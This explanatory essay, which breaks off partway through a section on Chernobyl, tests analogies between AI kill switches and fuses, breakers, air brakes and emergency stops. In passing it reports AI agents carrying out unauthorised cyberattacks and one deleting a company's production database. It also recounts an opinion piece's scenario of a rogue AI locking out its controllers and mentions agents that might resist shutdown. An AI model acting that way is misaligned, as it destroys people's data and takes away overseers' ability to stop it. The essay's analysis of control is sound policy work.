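# Kill switches, fuses, anti-lock brakes and prescription rules as models for controlling AI

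## What a safety mechanism does and how to test a comparison with AI

Proposals for controlling artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow from older ways of protecting people, such as emergency stops on machines, fuses in electrical circuits, anti-lock brakes on cars and prescription requirements for certain drugs. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from California, used this comparison to argue for his AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the federal government order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. Kill switches are "not exotic", Lieu wrote in *AI is already too powerful*, an August 2026 opinion article. People already build them into manufacturing plants, subways, power grids and jet skis. In the AI debate, "kill switch" covers any technical and legal means of halting or restricting a running AI system in an emergency.

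Lieu's list also includes the iPhone, which its owner can erase remotely after a theft, and three US agencies that take contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars off the market. These work in different ways. A factory worker presses an emergency stop. A jet ski's engine stops without anyone deciding to stop it, because a rider who falls off pulls loose a cord connected to the engine's cut-off. The command to erase a stolen phone takes effect only once the phone is online. A recall reaches a whole product line over days or weeks and depends on shops and owners to act, so it isn't a switch at all. Lieu is right that all of these are routine, but it matters which of them an AI kill switch would resemble.

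Four mechanisms cover most of what AI proposals borrow:

- An emergency stop is a control by which a person halts a machine to avert or reduce harm, usually a large red button within the operator's reach.
- A fuse is a thin piece of metal that melts when too much current flows through it, which breaks the circuit. A circuit breaker does the same job with a switch that someone can reset.
- Anti-lock brakes measure how fast each wheel is turning. When a wheel is about to lock under hard braking, they ease the brake pressure and restore it, many times a second, so that the driver can still steer.
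- A prescription rule makes the sale of a drug conditional on an order from a doctor or another authorised professional.

### Hazards, trips and safe states

A hazard is a possible source of harm. The blade of a bread slicer is a hazard even if it never cuts anyone. A trip is the automatic action of a protective device when a measured quantity passes a set limit. For example, a household circuit breaker trips when the kettle, the heater and the oven together draw more current than the wiring can carry. Engineers call it a nuisance trip when the device acts but there is no danger.

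A trip should put a system in a safe state, a condition it can stay in without causing harm. For a lift, that is standing still with the brakes on. A device is fail-safe if its own failure or loss of power leads to the safe state. Springs press a lift's brakes on and electric power holds them off, so a power cut stops the lift. Old railway semaphore signals worked in a similar way, with the arm going to "danger" if the cable snapped. US federal rules for train control (*49 C.F.R. Appendix C to Part 236*) apply this principle to electronics. When a single failure could create a hazard, the equipment must detect the failure and reach a "known safe state" before it wrongly operates anything physical.

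Some systems can't easily move to a safe state. *Fail-safe Systems*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, gives turbine engines and power distribution as fields where an unplanned move to the safe state is disruptive or costly. Engineers in these fields add monitoring that predicts faults and gradually brings the system to a safe state before they occur. Other equipment, which engineers call fail-operational, has to keep working when its controls fail. The right design depends on the system. A scheme that launched nuclear weapons whenever the launchers lost contact with their commanders would also count as fail-operational, and the United States rejected it.

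An interlock is a device that makes a dangerous action impossible until some condition is met. For example, a microwave oven will not heat until the door is closed.

"Safety mechanism" has a narrower meaning in parts of engineering. The chip maker Microchip's glossary, *Abbreviations and Definitions*, defines it as a technical solution that detects faults or controls failures in order to reach or keep a safe state. A fuse fits this definition because a short circuit is a fault. But the definition leaves out much of what an emergency stop is for, since a lathe that catches a worker's sleeve is working as designed. The wider meaning is more useful for AI, because harm may come from a fault, from a person who misuses the system, or from a system that pursues the wrong goal effectively.

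### Who or what decides

A fuse acts quickly and needs no attention, but it responds to only one quantity, at a limit its designer fixed in advance. An emergency stop needs a person to press it. That person can react to a danger nobody foresaw, but only if they are present, notice the danger and reach the button in time. A prescription rule acts earlier than either, by controlling who gets the drug. It relies on doctors and pharmacists to apply it, and it loses most of its effect once someone has the tablets.

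These distinctions are less clear in real devices. With anti-lock brakes, the driver decides to brake and the controller corrects how the brakes are applied while the car keeps moving. The microwave's interlock and a prescription rule both set a condition beforehand, but the interlock enforces its condition mechanically, while the prescription rule relies on a pharmacist to spot a forged prescription.

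AI proposals come in all of these forms. Some developers build software that automatically cuts off a model's answer. Lieu's bill would let officials order a halt. Companies also practise restricted access, offering a model, or some of its abilities, only to vetted users.

### What there is to stop

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights until the model performs well on its training material. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most leading companies keep their weights secret, but others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

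Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, as happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question, usually on servers in a distant data centre. A bread slicer has one motor and one plug, so it is clear what turning it off means, but "turning off an AI" could mean ending one task, halting all inference on one company's servers, or destroying every copy of the weights.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that by December 2026 frontier models were solving complex, multi-step problems on their own, and some had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

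Attacks of that kind require an AI agent, which is an AI system that acts through tools, such as by running code or using the internet. When Lieu tried an agent, he opened a new email account for it because he could not predict what it would do with his real one. This was a small-scale access rule. He also recounts how an agent deleted a software company's entire production database in April 2026 while trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials. An emergency stop would have helped that company only if somebody had anticipated the deletion.

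### What makes an analogy informative

The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave the standard account of analogy in *Structure-Mapping* (1983), where she argued that an analogy is a claim that a set of relations in one domain also holds in another. It hardly matters whether the objects resemble each other. A battery is like a reservoir because both store potential energy and release it to power something else. Both may also be cylindrical, but that doesn't make the comparison any better or worse.

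Gentner's theory separates attributes, which describe one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). To draw an analogy, a person pairs up the objects, discards the attributes and tries to carry over the relations. Some relations don't carry over. When the atom is compared with the solar system, "more massive than" applies to the nucleus and electron as it does to the sun and planet, but "hotter than" does not. According to Gentner, this is because mass belongs to a connected system with distance, attraction and orbit, in which a change in one alters the others, and temperature is not part of that system. She called this preference for connected relations the systematicity principle. Two things that share attributes but no relations, such as a sunflower and the sun, form what she called a "mere appearance" match, which explains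 very little.

Applied to a kill switch, the theory picks out a chain of causes. On a bread slicer, pressing the button cuts the current, the loss of current stops the blade, and a stopped blade cannot injure anyone. The AI version replaces the button with a shutdown order, the current with inference and the blade with an agent. Each link in the new chain needs separate evidence: that the order ends inference, that ending inference stops the agent, and that no harm continues after the agent has stopped. Painting the control red would add only a match in appearance. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article against such laws, opens with a scene in which the first link fails because a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its controllers out. The article treats the scene as science fiction, but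 the scene still identifies a link that supporters of a kill switch have to secure.

Some of the inferences an analogy suggests are wrong. Gentner's later survey, *Analogy* (2025), gives the usual checks: the inferences must fit together structurally, must not contradict what people already know about the new case, and should be relevant to the goal if someone is pursuing one. The survey also gives a reason for caution about comparisons that come to mind easily. In an experiment that Trench and Minervino published in 2015, participants had to make a persuasive argument about a scenario that matched the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also looked like the film on the surface, 70% drew on it, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. So the fact that "kill switch" comes to mind easily is only weak evidence that it fits. It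 isn't evidence against the fit either, because, as Gentner points out, things that look alike in ordinary life often do work alike.

In policy, a poor analogy can end up in a statute. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI and sorts them by what they describe: what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works (an agent, an optimisation process), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what it is for (a weapon, an adviser) and what side effects it has (a pollutant). The list includes "frontier", as in "frontier model", which suggests a wild territory beyond the reach of law. Maas found that metaphors have an influence at every stage from invention to court judgments, but that this influence is limited. In a 2011 experiment he cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured policing more than people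 who read about it as a "virus", but policing was the more popular answer in both groups.

Some proposals model an international AI body on an existing one, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Maas calls these "reflected analogies" because comparing the institutions also implies a comparison between AI and whatever the older institution handles. Proposals based on safety devices imply a similar comparison. Anyone who proposes a fuse for AI assumes that the danger behaves like current, a single quantity with a known limit. A prescription rule treats AI as a drug, and a recall treats it as a consumer product. Maas warns that the product framing can miss risks that arise during development, before there is a product to recall.

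He also points out that lawmakers often regulate a measurable proxy for what worries them, and that the proxy can become less accurate over time. In the 1990s, US export controls covered "high-performance computers" above fixed thresholds, which did not account for how quickly the technology was changing.

Some computer scientists would rather avoid analogies. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, argues that AI based on deep learning is fundamentally new and that nobody understands it well enough to draw confident parallels. This is a good reason not to infer that a control will work on AI because a similar one works on a lathe, but a weaker reason not to use the lathe to find out what to check. Gentner notes that matching up two cases tends to highlight differences between the parts that play the same role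 in each, and those differences are most of what one wants to know about a proposed safety control.

### Five questions

The five questions below are meant to identify such differences. They cover only whether a control would work, so they are narrower than the questions Maas suggests about what a metaphor emphasizes, what it hides and what it implies for regulation. A bad answer doesn't necessarily invalidate a comparison, since it may only mean that the AI version needs a part that the original doesn't.

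1. Does the trigger measure the hazard itself? Many smoke alarms respond to particles in the air, so burnt toast can set them off as well as a house fire.
2. Is the stopped state safe? A car with a failing engine can pull over, but an aircraft over the ocean cannot.
3. Does the guard work without the cooperation of what it guards? A fence holds a dog that wants to leave, while a shouted command works only on a dog that obeys.
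4. Can users or owners bypass it, and do they gain by doing so? Anyone carrying boxes through a fire door all morning saves effort by wedging it open.
5. Who may trigger it, and who may reset it? Anybody in an office building can set off the fire alarm, but the fire brigade decides when people go back in.

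## Fuses and circuit breakers, 1803 to today

Metal parts that melt to prevent something worse were used in steam boilers before homes had electricity. James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi), and he opposed higher pressures because he expected explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States built high-pressure engines anyway. On 8 September 1803, a boiler exploded at Greenwich. According to Richard Hills's *Power from Steam*, quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (Yodaiken, 2005), the boy trained to work the engine had gone to catch eels, and a labourer stopped the engine without releasing the safety valve. Trevithick blamed his fireman for leaving the boiler short of water, and he introduced the fusible plug the same year.

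### Plugs, valves and steamboats

A fusible plug is a threaded metal cylinder with a core of metal that melts at a low temperature. Engineers screw it into the top plate of the firebox, where the boiler water covers it and keeps it cool. If the water falls too low, the core melts and a blast of steam into the firebox warns the crew. The hole this leaves is too small to release much pressure or put out the fire, so someone still has to act. In 1948 at least one plug melted on a British express locomotive, but the crew didn't notice because the draught carried the steam away from them. Both water gauges were also faulty, and the firebox failed later that day.

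A weight or spring holds a safety valve shut until the steam pushes hard enough to lift it, and the valve closes again when the pressure drops. Tying the valve down or adding weight raises the limit, and boiler crews had a reason to do this because more pressure meant more power. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson writes in an essay on steam engines and software (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021) that designers had assumed owners and operators would behave rationally and competently. She says most of them had little training and could get more work done by overriding the safety devices, and that engineers themselves didn't yet understand what went on inside a boiler. Explosions kept increasing after valves and plugs came into use.

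Weak boilers seem to have caused more explosions than tampering did. In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), Marten, the chief engineer of an English boiler insurance company, listed 1,046 explosions that had killed 4,076 people. He attributed 137 of them to excess pressure from wedged or overweighted safety valves or other carelessness, about a fifth of the 649 cases for which he gave a cause, though he thought many of the recorded causes were wrong. The weak boilers included 145 that had worn out or corroded, 125 that had faulty construction or had gone without repairs, and 119 in which an internal tube collapsed. A safety valve set for a new boiler can't protect one that rust has thinned, because the valve responds only to pressure, while the danger also depends on how much pressure the metal can still bear.

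In the United States, steamboat explosions caused the most alarm. The Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 of them killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Congress first legislated in 1838, requiring boiler inspections twice a year but giving inspectors no criteria. Boat owners paid the inspectors $5 a visit, their only income from the job, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent.

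In 1852, the U.S. Congress passed a second, much more specific law. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and pump it to a set margin above its working pressure. For high-pressure boilers, the test pressure was one and a half times the working pressure. The law capped the working pressure of a standard high-pressure boiler at 110 psi and forbade anyone to load a valve beyond the approved limit. It also let inspectors take one safety valve "wholly from the control of all persons engaged in navigating such vessel". Inspectors decided whether safety required this locked valve, though later accounts sometimes describe it as compulsory.

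The same law required fusible alloys. On a boat's outside boilers, the alloy had to melt at the temperature of steam at the highest permitted pressure, and on the other boilers at the temperature of steam at 10 psi more. This required a precise melting point, because steam at 120 psi is only about 3°C hotter than steam at 110 psi. The alloys also deteriorated with age. The Scottish engineer William Rankine, quoted in Farm Collector, wrote that "little confidence is now placed in this contrivance", because it had failed completely in several explosions. From 1888 the US inspection service required plugs of pure tin, which melts at 232°C, well above the temperature of steam at 110 psi. Such a plug could still detect low water, but it could no longer serve as a pressure limit. Even tin plugs sometimes developed a crust of oxide, and tests in the 1920s found used plugs that would not have melted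 below 1,000°C. The plug isn't fail-safe, because this fault gives no sign until the boiler runs dry.

Historians disagree about how much the laws achieved. John Burke's "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966) describes an unregulated industry that failed and a reluctant Congress that finally brought it under control. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi tested this account in a 1994 draft paper in economic history, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, using estimates of how far people travelled on the western rivers. Explosions per million person-miles fell from about 0.08 in 1825 to about 0.006 in 1851, before the second law, and averaged roughly 0.002 from 1853 to 1860.

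In Langlois and colleagues' statistical model, the 1838 law had no detectable effect, but the 1852 law did. The earlier trend would have produced 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853, when the actual figure was 0.0022. By 1860 the projected figure had fallen to 0.0037, while the actual figure was again 0.0022. Langlois and colleagues credit the pressure tests above all, but eight years of data can't fully separate the law's effect from that of other changes, such as the separately driven "doctor" pump. Until shortly before 1852, the pumps that fed a boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did, and most explosions happened at or near docks. The doctor pump kept supplying water while the boat stood still, which removed much of the danger the fusible plug was there to detect.

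### How a fuse works

In the 1880s, Thomas Edison campaigned against high-voltage electricity as too dangerous, much as Watt had against high-pressure steam. His rival Elihu Thomson argued for making it safe with protective devices. Edison's low-voltage systems also needed protection. The Henry Ford's museum record *Edison Size #1 Safety Fuse, circa 1883* describes a wood and brass fuse slightly over an inch high. Fuses of this kind burned out when a short circuit or an overload threatened to overheat the wires.

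A fuse sits in series with the circuit it protects, which means that all the current in the circuit passes through it. Current I flowing through a resistance R produces heat at the rate I²R, so doubling the current quadruples the heating. The fuse wire, or element, also loses heat to its surroundings, and it loses more the hotter it gets. Engineers can write the balance as

C × dT/dt = I²R − h(T − T₀)

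where T is the temperature of the element, T₀ that of its surroundings, C the heat needed to warm the element by one degree, and h the rate at which heat escapes per degree of difference. At the fuse's rated current the two terms on the right balance at a temperature below the melting point, and the fuse can carry that current for years. At a high enough current they never balance, and the element melts.

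Current keeps flowing briefly after the fuse element melts, because an electric arc forms across the gap. The arc is a channel of gas and metal vapour hot enough to conduct. The fuse has to put it out, and may burst if the supply can deliver more current than the fuse is built to interrupt. Many industrial fuses have sand around the element. The arc melts some of the sand, which absorbs heat and helps extinguish the arc. Alternating mains current also helps, because it falls to zero 100 or 120 times a second, and the arc can go out each time.

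Manufacturers publish a time-current curve for each fuse, which shows how long it takes to melt at each current. A short circuit melts the fuse almost instantly, but a modest overload may take minutes or hours to do so. This delay lets a motor draw a brief surge as it starts.

For short circuits the curve follows a simple rule. The element melts so fast that almost no heat escapes, so the second term on the right can be dropped. What remains is a fixed amount of heat needed to bring the element to its melting point and melt it, and the current supplies that heat in proportion to I² × t. Each fuse therefore has a melting value, written I²t and measured in ampere-squared seconds (A²s). Engineers often call it melting energy, although strictly one has to multiply it by the resistance to get an energy. Take a fuse with a melting value of 100 A²s:

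- At 200 A it melts in 100 ÷ 200² = 0.0025 seconds, or 2.5 milliseconds.
- At 1,000 A it melts in 100 ÷ 1,000² = 0.0001 seconds, or 0.1 milliseconds.

A fuse melts 25 times faster at five times the current. In a 50 Hz supply, the current takes 5 milliseconds to rise from zero to its peak, so a fuse this fast can cut off a large fault before the current peaks.

The formula is wrong for slow overloads. It predicts that the same fuse will melt after one second at 10 A, but a fuse with this melting value might well be rated for 10 A and carry it indefinitely. Over a second or more, the escaping heat is no longer negligible. Below a certain current, heat escapes as fast as the current produces it, so the element never melts. Engineers therefore use the measured curve for overloads and I²t for short circuits.

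Cables also have an I²t limit, beyond which heat ruins their insulation. The electrician chooses a fuse that melts before the cable reaches its limit, and the comparison is reliable because the same current heats both.

Some electrical fires start without any excess current. A loose connection can glow while the circuit carries a normal load, and a cooker can set fire to a pan of oil while drawing the current it was designed for. *Consumers Can Prevent Home Electrical Fires*, a 1990 notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, put the annual toll in American homes at 160,000 electrical fires and some 900 deaths, at a time when nearly every home had fuses or breakers. Most of the fires associated with electrical products involved ranges and ovens.

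### Breakers and selectivity

A typical household circuit breaker contains two trip mechanisms. The thermal trip is a strip of two bonded metals that expand by different amounts when current warms them, so the strip bends and eventually releases a latch. It handles slow overloads and, like a fuse, takes time to act. The magnetic trip is a coil that pulls the latch open almost at once when the current reaches several times the breaker's rating, as in a short circuit. In both cases a spring then snaps the contacts apart, and a stack of metal plates splits the arc between them into short pieces and cools it. The term "circuit breaker" is now also used for trading halts in financial markets and for a method of cutting off harmful output from language models.

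Resetting a breaker is more convenient than replacing a fuse, but it removes a pause in which someone might ask why the fuse blew. A person who resets a breaker without finding the fault restores power to it. Most breakers are "trip-free", though, so the contacts will open even if someone holds the lever in the "on" position. Unlike a fuse, a breaker also has moving parts, which can stick after years of disuse.

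Large installations have several protective devices in a row, for example one for the building, one for each floor and one for each circuit. If a kettle short-circuits, the fault current flows through all three, but the device nearest the fault should open first, so that the other two stay closed and the rest of the building keeps its power. Engineers call this selectivity. Without it, a faulty kettle in a hospital could put out the lights in an operating theatre.

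For fuses, the calculation again uses I²t. Suppose the circuit's fuse needs 100 A²s to melt and lets through another 200 A²s while its arc burns out. The floor's fuse must then have a melting value comfortably above the total of 300 A²s, or it may melt as well. With breakers, engineers often delay the upstream device by a fraction of a second. The delay lets a fault just below the upstream breaker, where no smaller device can clear it, burn for longer.

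### Protecting people

A fuse protects wiring but does little for someone who touches a live wire while standing on damp ground. The human body might have a resistance of about 1,500 ohms in such a case, though this varies greatly with the skin and the contact. At the American household voltage of 120 volts, 80 milliamps would flow through the person, which can disrupt the heart's rhythm within a second or so. A 15-amp fuse can carry almost 200 times that current all day without melting. A smaller fuse wouldn't help, because one that melted at a few milliamps would blow as soon as anybody switched on a lamp.

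Charles Dalziel, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, studied the effects of current on people and animals, and in 1961 he invented the ground-fault circuit interrupter. It compares the current flowing out through one wire with the current returning through the other, which are normally equal. Both wires pass through a ring-shaped magnetic core, where their opposite magnetic effects cancel. If some of the current returns by another route, such as through a person to the ground, the effects no longer cancel, and a sensing coil on the core detects the difference and opens the circuit. The interrupter lets a heater draw 12 amps but trips when a few thousandths of an amp leak.

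American interrupters for protecting people trip at about 5 milliamps. Dalziel's research helps explain this limit. At slightly higher currents, the muscles of the hand can clamp shut, so that a person can't let go of the wire. European equivalents usually trip at 30 milliamps, which protects the heart but may leave someone gripping the wire until the device acts. The higher limit causes fewer nuisance trips, because small harmless leaks from several appliances on one circuit can add up. Neither version helps a person who touches both wires of the circuit and nothing else, because the current through the body returns by the normal route, leaving no difference to detect. The electronics can also fail while the power stays on, so the devices have a test button.

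Much of the apparent four-fifths fall in American electrocution deaths since 1990 comes from a change in the agency's rule for which deaths to include. In its 1990 notice the commission counted some 300 people electrocuted in or around American homes each year. A later CPSC report gives an average of 60 deaths a year associated with consumer products for 2002 to 2004, and *Are People Being Electrocuted By Common Consumer Goods?*, a web article that draws on the agency's figures, also gives 60 a year for 2004 to 2013. Under the old rule, the average for 2001 to 2003 was about 170 a year.

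The estimates have other limits. CPSC staff extrapolate them from the death certificates that reach the agency. CPSC's *Electrocution Report 2004 to 2013* rounds them to the nearest 10 and notes that the agency could not have addressed every death. In 2010, an unusually large share of the deaths happened while people were doing repairs at home. CPSC's *Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products* (2023), which covers 2011 to 2020, excludes deaths at work. Workplace figures are more reliable, according to the electrical safety organisation ESFI, because US officials count each fatal injury and check it against at least two sources. None of these totals separates homes with interrupters from homes without them, so the case that interrupters save lives rests mainly on the physiology and on tests of the device. The national figures are at most consistent with it.

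### Coins and oversized fuses

Many older American homes had screw-in fuses with the same thread as a light bulb. A 30-amp fuse fit the socket of a 15-amp circuit, where it could stay intact while the wire in the wall overheated. A cruder way to keep the power on was to put a penny in the socket behind the blown fuse. The coin completed the circuit and would carry far more current than the wiring could handle. British fuse boxes had rewirable fuse carriers instead of these sockets, and a straightened paper clip would fit in them. The evidence for how common these practices were is mostly anecdotal. The editor of a website that reprints Radio-Electronics' *How Fuses Work* (1961) introduces the penny with "We've all heard stories."

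People bypass a blown fuse because the house is dark, the shops may have shut, and the wiring is unlikely to catch fire that night. Steamboat crews faced a similar choice but had more to gain, because tying down the safety valve gave them power they couldn't otherwise have had.

Manufacturers answered with the Type S fuse. In *S fuse*, a discussion on a trade forum, an electrician who posts as mxslick explains that the fuse screws into an adapter that can't be removed from the socket, and that the adapter's thread differs between ranges of current, so a fuse with too high a rating won't fit. Another electrician in the discussion adds that a penny won't bypass it. Like the locked valve of 1852, the Type S fuse takes control of the limit away from the person who benefits from raising it, but it needs no inspector. It does depend on the installer having chosen the right adapter. A determined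 owner can still rewire the circuit, but that takes tools and time, and most people who used a penny wanted the lights back on quickly.

### What a fuse depends on

Fuses are cheap and reliable largely because one measurable quantity, the current, directly causes the harm they prevent. The current heats the wire by the same process that melts the fuse. Fuses are less useful when the harm depends less directly on the size of the current. A loose connection can overheat at a normal load, and a current too small to damage the wiring can kill a person. Dalziel's interrupter shows that a new measurement can solve such a problem when a more sensitive version of the old one may be useless.

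The fuse also has to be in series with what it protects, so that when it opens, the current has no other path. A coin in the fuse socket defeats the fuse by letting current bypass it. In a building with a second supply, such as a generator or solar panels with a battery, a fuse on the mains side can open while the second supply keeps the wires live.

Finally, the hazard doesn't adapt to the safeguard. Installing a fuse doesn't make short circuits stay just under the current that would melt it. An engineer can therefore test a sample of fuses in a laboratory and expect the rest of the batch to behave the same way behind a wall for 30 years. Steam didn't adapt to the boiler's safety valve either, but the pressure also depended on a crew who knew where the valve was and gained by holding it shut. Testing the valve alone could not have predicted what they would do.

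## Emergency stops on trains, machines and reactors, 1872 to today

Unlike a fuse, a train needs someone to stop it. On early American trains, brakemen jumped from car to car to set each car's brakes by hand. Many died or were badly injured, according to the website *Railroad History*, and the train might still stop too late.

In 1869 George Westinghouse invented a train brake that used compressed air. The driver let air into a pipe that ran the length of the train, and its pressure applied the brakes. Railway Wonders of the World explains that the air took time to reach the last carriage. And if the train broke in two, when it badly needed brakes, the hoses tore apart, the air escaped and the brake was useless.

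### The automatic air brake

Westinghouse's automatic brake, patented in 1872, uses pressure in the pipe to hold the brakes off. It works in three steps:

1. A pump on the locomotive fills the pipe with compressed air. Some of the air passes into a reservoir on each car, until the reservoir and the pipe are at the same pressure.
2. To brake, the driver lets air out of the pipe. The reservoir now has the higher pressure, and the difference moves a piston in a device called the triple valve. The piston cuts the reservoir off from the pipe and connects it to the brake cylinder, so air stored on the car itself presses the brakes on.
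3. To release the brakes, the driver raises the pressure in the pipe again. The piston moves back, the air in the brake cylinder escapes and the reservoir refills.

If the train breaks in two, the pipe loses its air and both halves stop. ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes the system as fail-safe because "any failure in the train line" applied the brakes. This is a slight overstatement, because a closed valve between two cars leaves the brakes behind it without a signal, and a very slow leak may never create enough pressure difference to move the piston.

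Locomotives also have their own brakes, which work more like Westinghouse's first design because air pressure holds them on. In July 2013, a driver in Quebec left an oil train on a slope with these brakes applied and hand brakes set on only a few vehicles. The lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut down its engine. This was the right response to the fire, but it also cut off the air supply to the brakes, which were the main thing keeping the train from rolling downhill. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and 47 people died.

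### The dead-man control

The automatic brake doesn't help if the driver collapses. *What the heck is an AUTOMATIC AIR BRAKE?* (1974), a training manual from the railway's WP Operating Department, told new staff that the brake was "not truly 'automatic'" because it needed a skilled driver unless the train accidentally separated.

Steam locomotives carried a fireman who could take over from the driver. Electric trains could run with one person in the cab, so from about 1900 railways fitted a dead-man control, a handle or pedal that the driver has to hold down while the train is moving. If the driver lets go, the power goes off and the brakes come on.

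Holding down a pedal for hours is tiring. In February 1986, a freight train passed a stop signal near Hinton, Alberta, and hit a passenger train, killing 23 people. The public inquiry learned that drivers often put a worn-out brake shoe on the pedal to keep it down. Nobody could establish whether this driver had done so, because the collision destroyed the cab.

A driver can also defeat the control by accident. In January 2003, a driver near Waterfall in New South Wales had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs kept the pedal down. The train derailed on a 60 km/h curve at about 117 km/h. He and six passengers died. Marks near the pedal suggested that other drivers had been wedging it with the stick of a signal flag.

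A dead-man pedal detects pressure from a foot, which doesn't guarantee that the driver is alert. Many newer trains therefore have a vigilance device, which sounds an alarm from time to time and stops the train unless the driver responds within a few seconds. Weighing down the pedal with a brake shoe won't defeat this device, but a drowsy driver may learn to respond to the alarm out of habit.

### The red button

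Two international standards set most of the rules for emergency stops on machines. ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop itself, and IEC 60204-1 covers a machine's electrical equipment. The button is red, on a yellow background where possible, and must work with a single action. In a typical design, current flows through the button's contacts while the machine is running. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart, which interrupts the current and stops the machine. A broken wire also interrupts the current and stops the machine, much as a broken hose stops a train.

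IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three ways of stopping:

- A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. The moving parts coast to rest unless a mechanical brake stops them.
- A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the machine under control and cuts the power once it is still.
- A category 2 stop slows the machine under control but leaves the power on afterwards.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1. Category 2 is useful for an ordinary pause, but it leaves the power on, so a fault in the controls could set the machine moving again. The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on the machine. A heavy saw blade might coast for a minute after a category 0 stop, whereas its motor could have stopped it in a few seconds. Some equipment, such as an electromagnet holding up a load, has to keep its power even in an emergency.

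Once pressed, the button latches, and the machine can't run until someone releases that same button by hand. Releasing it must not restart the machine, which needs a separate start command. Suppose a worker presses the button and reaches into a packing machine to free a jammed box. If releasing the button restarted the machine, a colleague who found it pressed and released it without seeing the worker could injure them.

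Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop may supplement guards and other protection but never replace them. One reason is that people take time to react. If a robot arm is moving at 2 metres per second and a bystander needs one second to notice the danger and press the button, the arm travels 2 metres before it begins to slow. If it then slows evenly to a stop over half a second, it travels another half metre.

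Early deaths involving industrial robots show other reasons emergency stops can fail. In January 1979, Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, to fetch parts. A one-ton machine that moved parts through the rack struck him from behind and killed him. It kept running, and his colleagues found him about half an hour later. A stop button could have saved him only if he or someone else had known the machine was coming.

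A robot killed Kenji Urada in July 1981 at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan. Opening the fence around the robot would have cut its power. According to press accounts, Urada jumped over the fence to check a fault and accidentally set the robot going, and its arm pinned him against another machine. His colleagues did not know how to stop it.

In July 1984, a die-casting worker in Michigan went behind a safety rail, apparently to clear up scrap metal, while a robot was operating. The back of the robot crushed him against a steel pole. He had finished a one-week course on robots three weeks earlier.

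Fences that are hard to climb and sensors that detect a person inside would have protected these men better than extra buttons. Some AI agents might try to prevent their own shutdown, which none of these machines would have done.

### Failure on demand

An emergency stop may go unused for years, and a fault in it can stay hidden all that time. Engineers therefore estimate its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when somebody needs it.

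This probability depends heavily on testing. Suppose a valve develops a hidden fault at an average rate of λ per year, and a technician tests it every T years and repairs whatever is wrong. A fault is equally likely to begin at any point between tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. As long as the result is small,

probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

For a valve that fails once in 50 years, λ is 0.02 per year. If it is tested every year, the probability that it fails when needed is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, or one failure in 100 demands. If the same valve is tested every five years, the probability is 0.05, or one in 20.

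Chemical plants and refineries use safety instrumented systems, which trip automatically. A sensor measures something such as the pressure in a tank, a controller compares it with a limit, and a valve closes if the pressure is too high. The standard IEC 61508 sorts such functions into four safety integrity levels. These are the levels for functions that have to act no more than about once a year:

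| Safety integrity level | Failures on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

A level applies to the whole chain. If the controller fails once in 10,000 demands and the valve once in 50, the function fails about once in 50, and even a perfect controller would hardly improve that.

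A second layer of protection helps a great deal if the layers fail independently. If each layer fails once in 100 demands, the probability that both fail on the same demand is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, such as a flood or a mistake by the technician who maintains them. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each layer also fails separately with probability 0.009, and both do so together with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about once in 930, which is more than ten times as likely as if the layers failed independently. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so making either layer more reliable on its own would achieve very little.

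In February 1983, two circuit breakers at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed to open when they should have tripped a reactor. Either one would have been enough, but both were the same type, and poor maintenance had left the same part sticking in each. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later, which worked because the manual control also operated the breakers through a different coil that did not stick. Investigators found that the breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier, and that nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual control at almost the same time.

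Replacing a hardware interlock with software can create a shared cause too, if the same program both runs the machine and guards it.

### Chernobyl: a stop that added power

Inside a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release heat and more neutrons. Reactivity measures whether this chain reaction is growing or shrinking. Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons, so pushing them in should reduce reactivity. A reactor's emergency stop, called a scram, pushes all the rods in quickly.

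At Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the emergency shutdown, or scram, probably made the accident worse. The main account is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. It revised a 1986 report that had followed the Soviet delegation in blaming the operators almost entirely.

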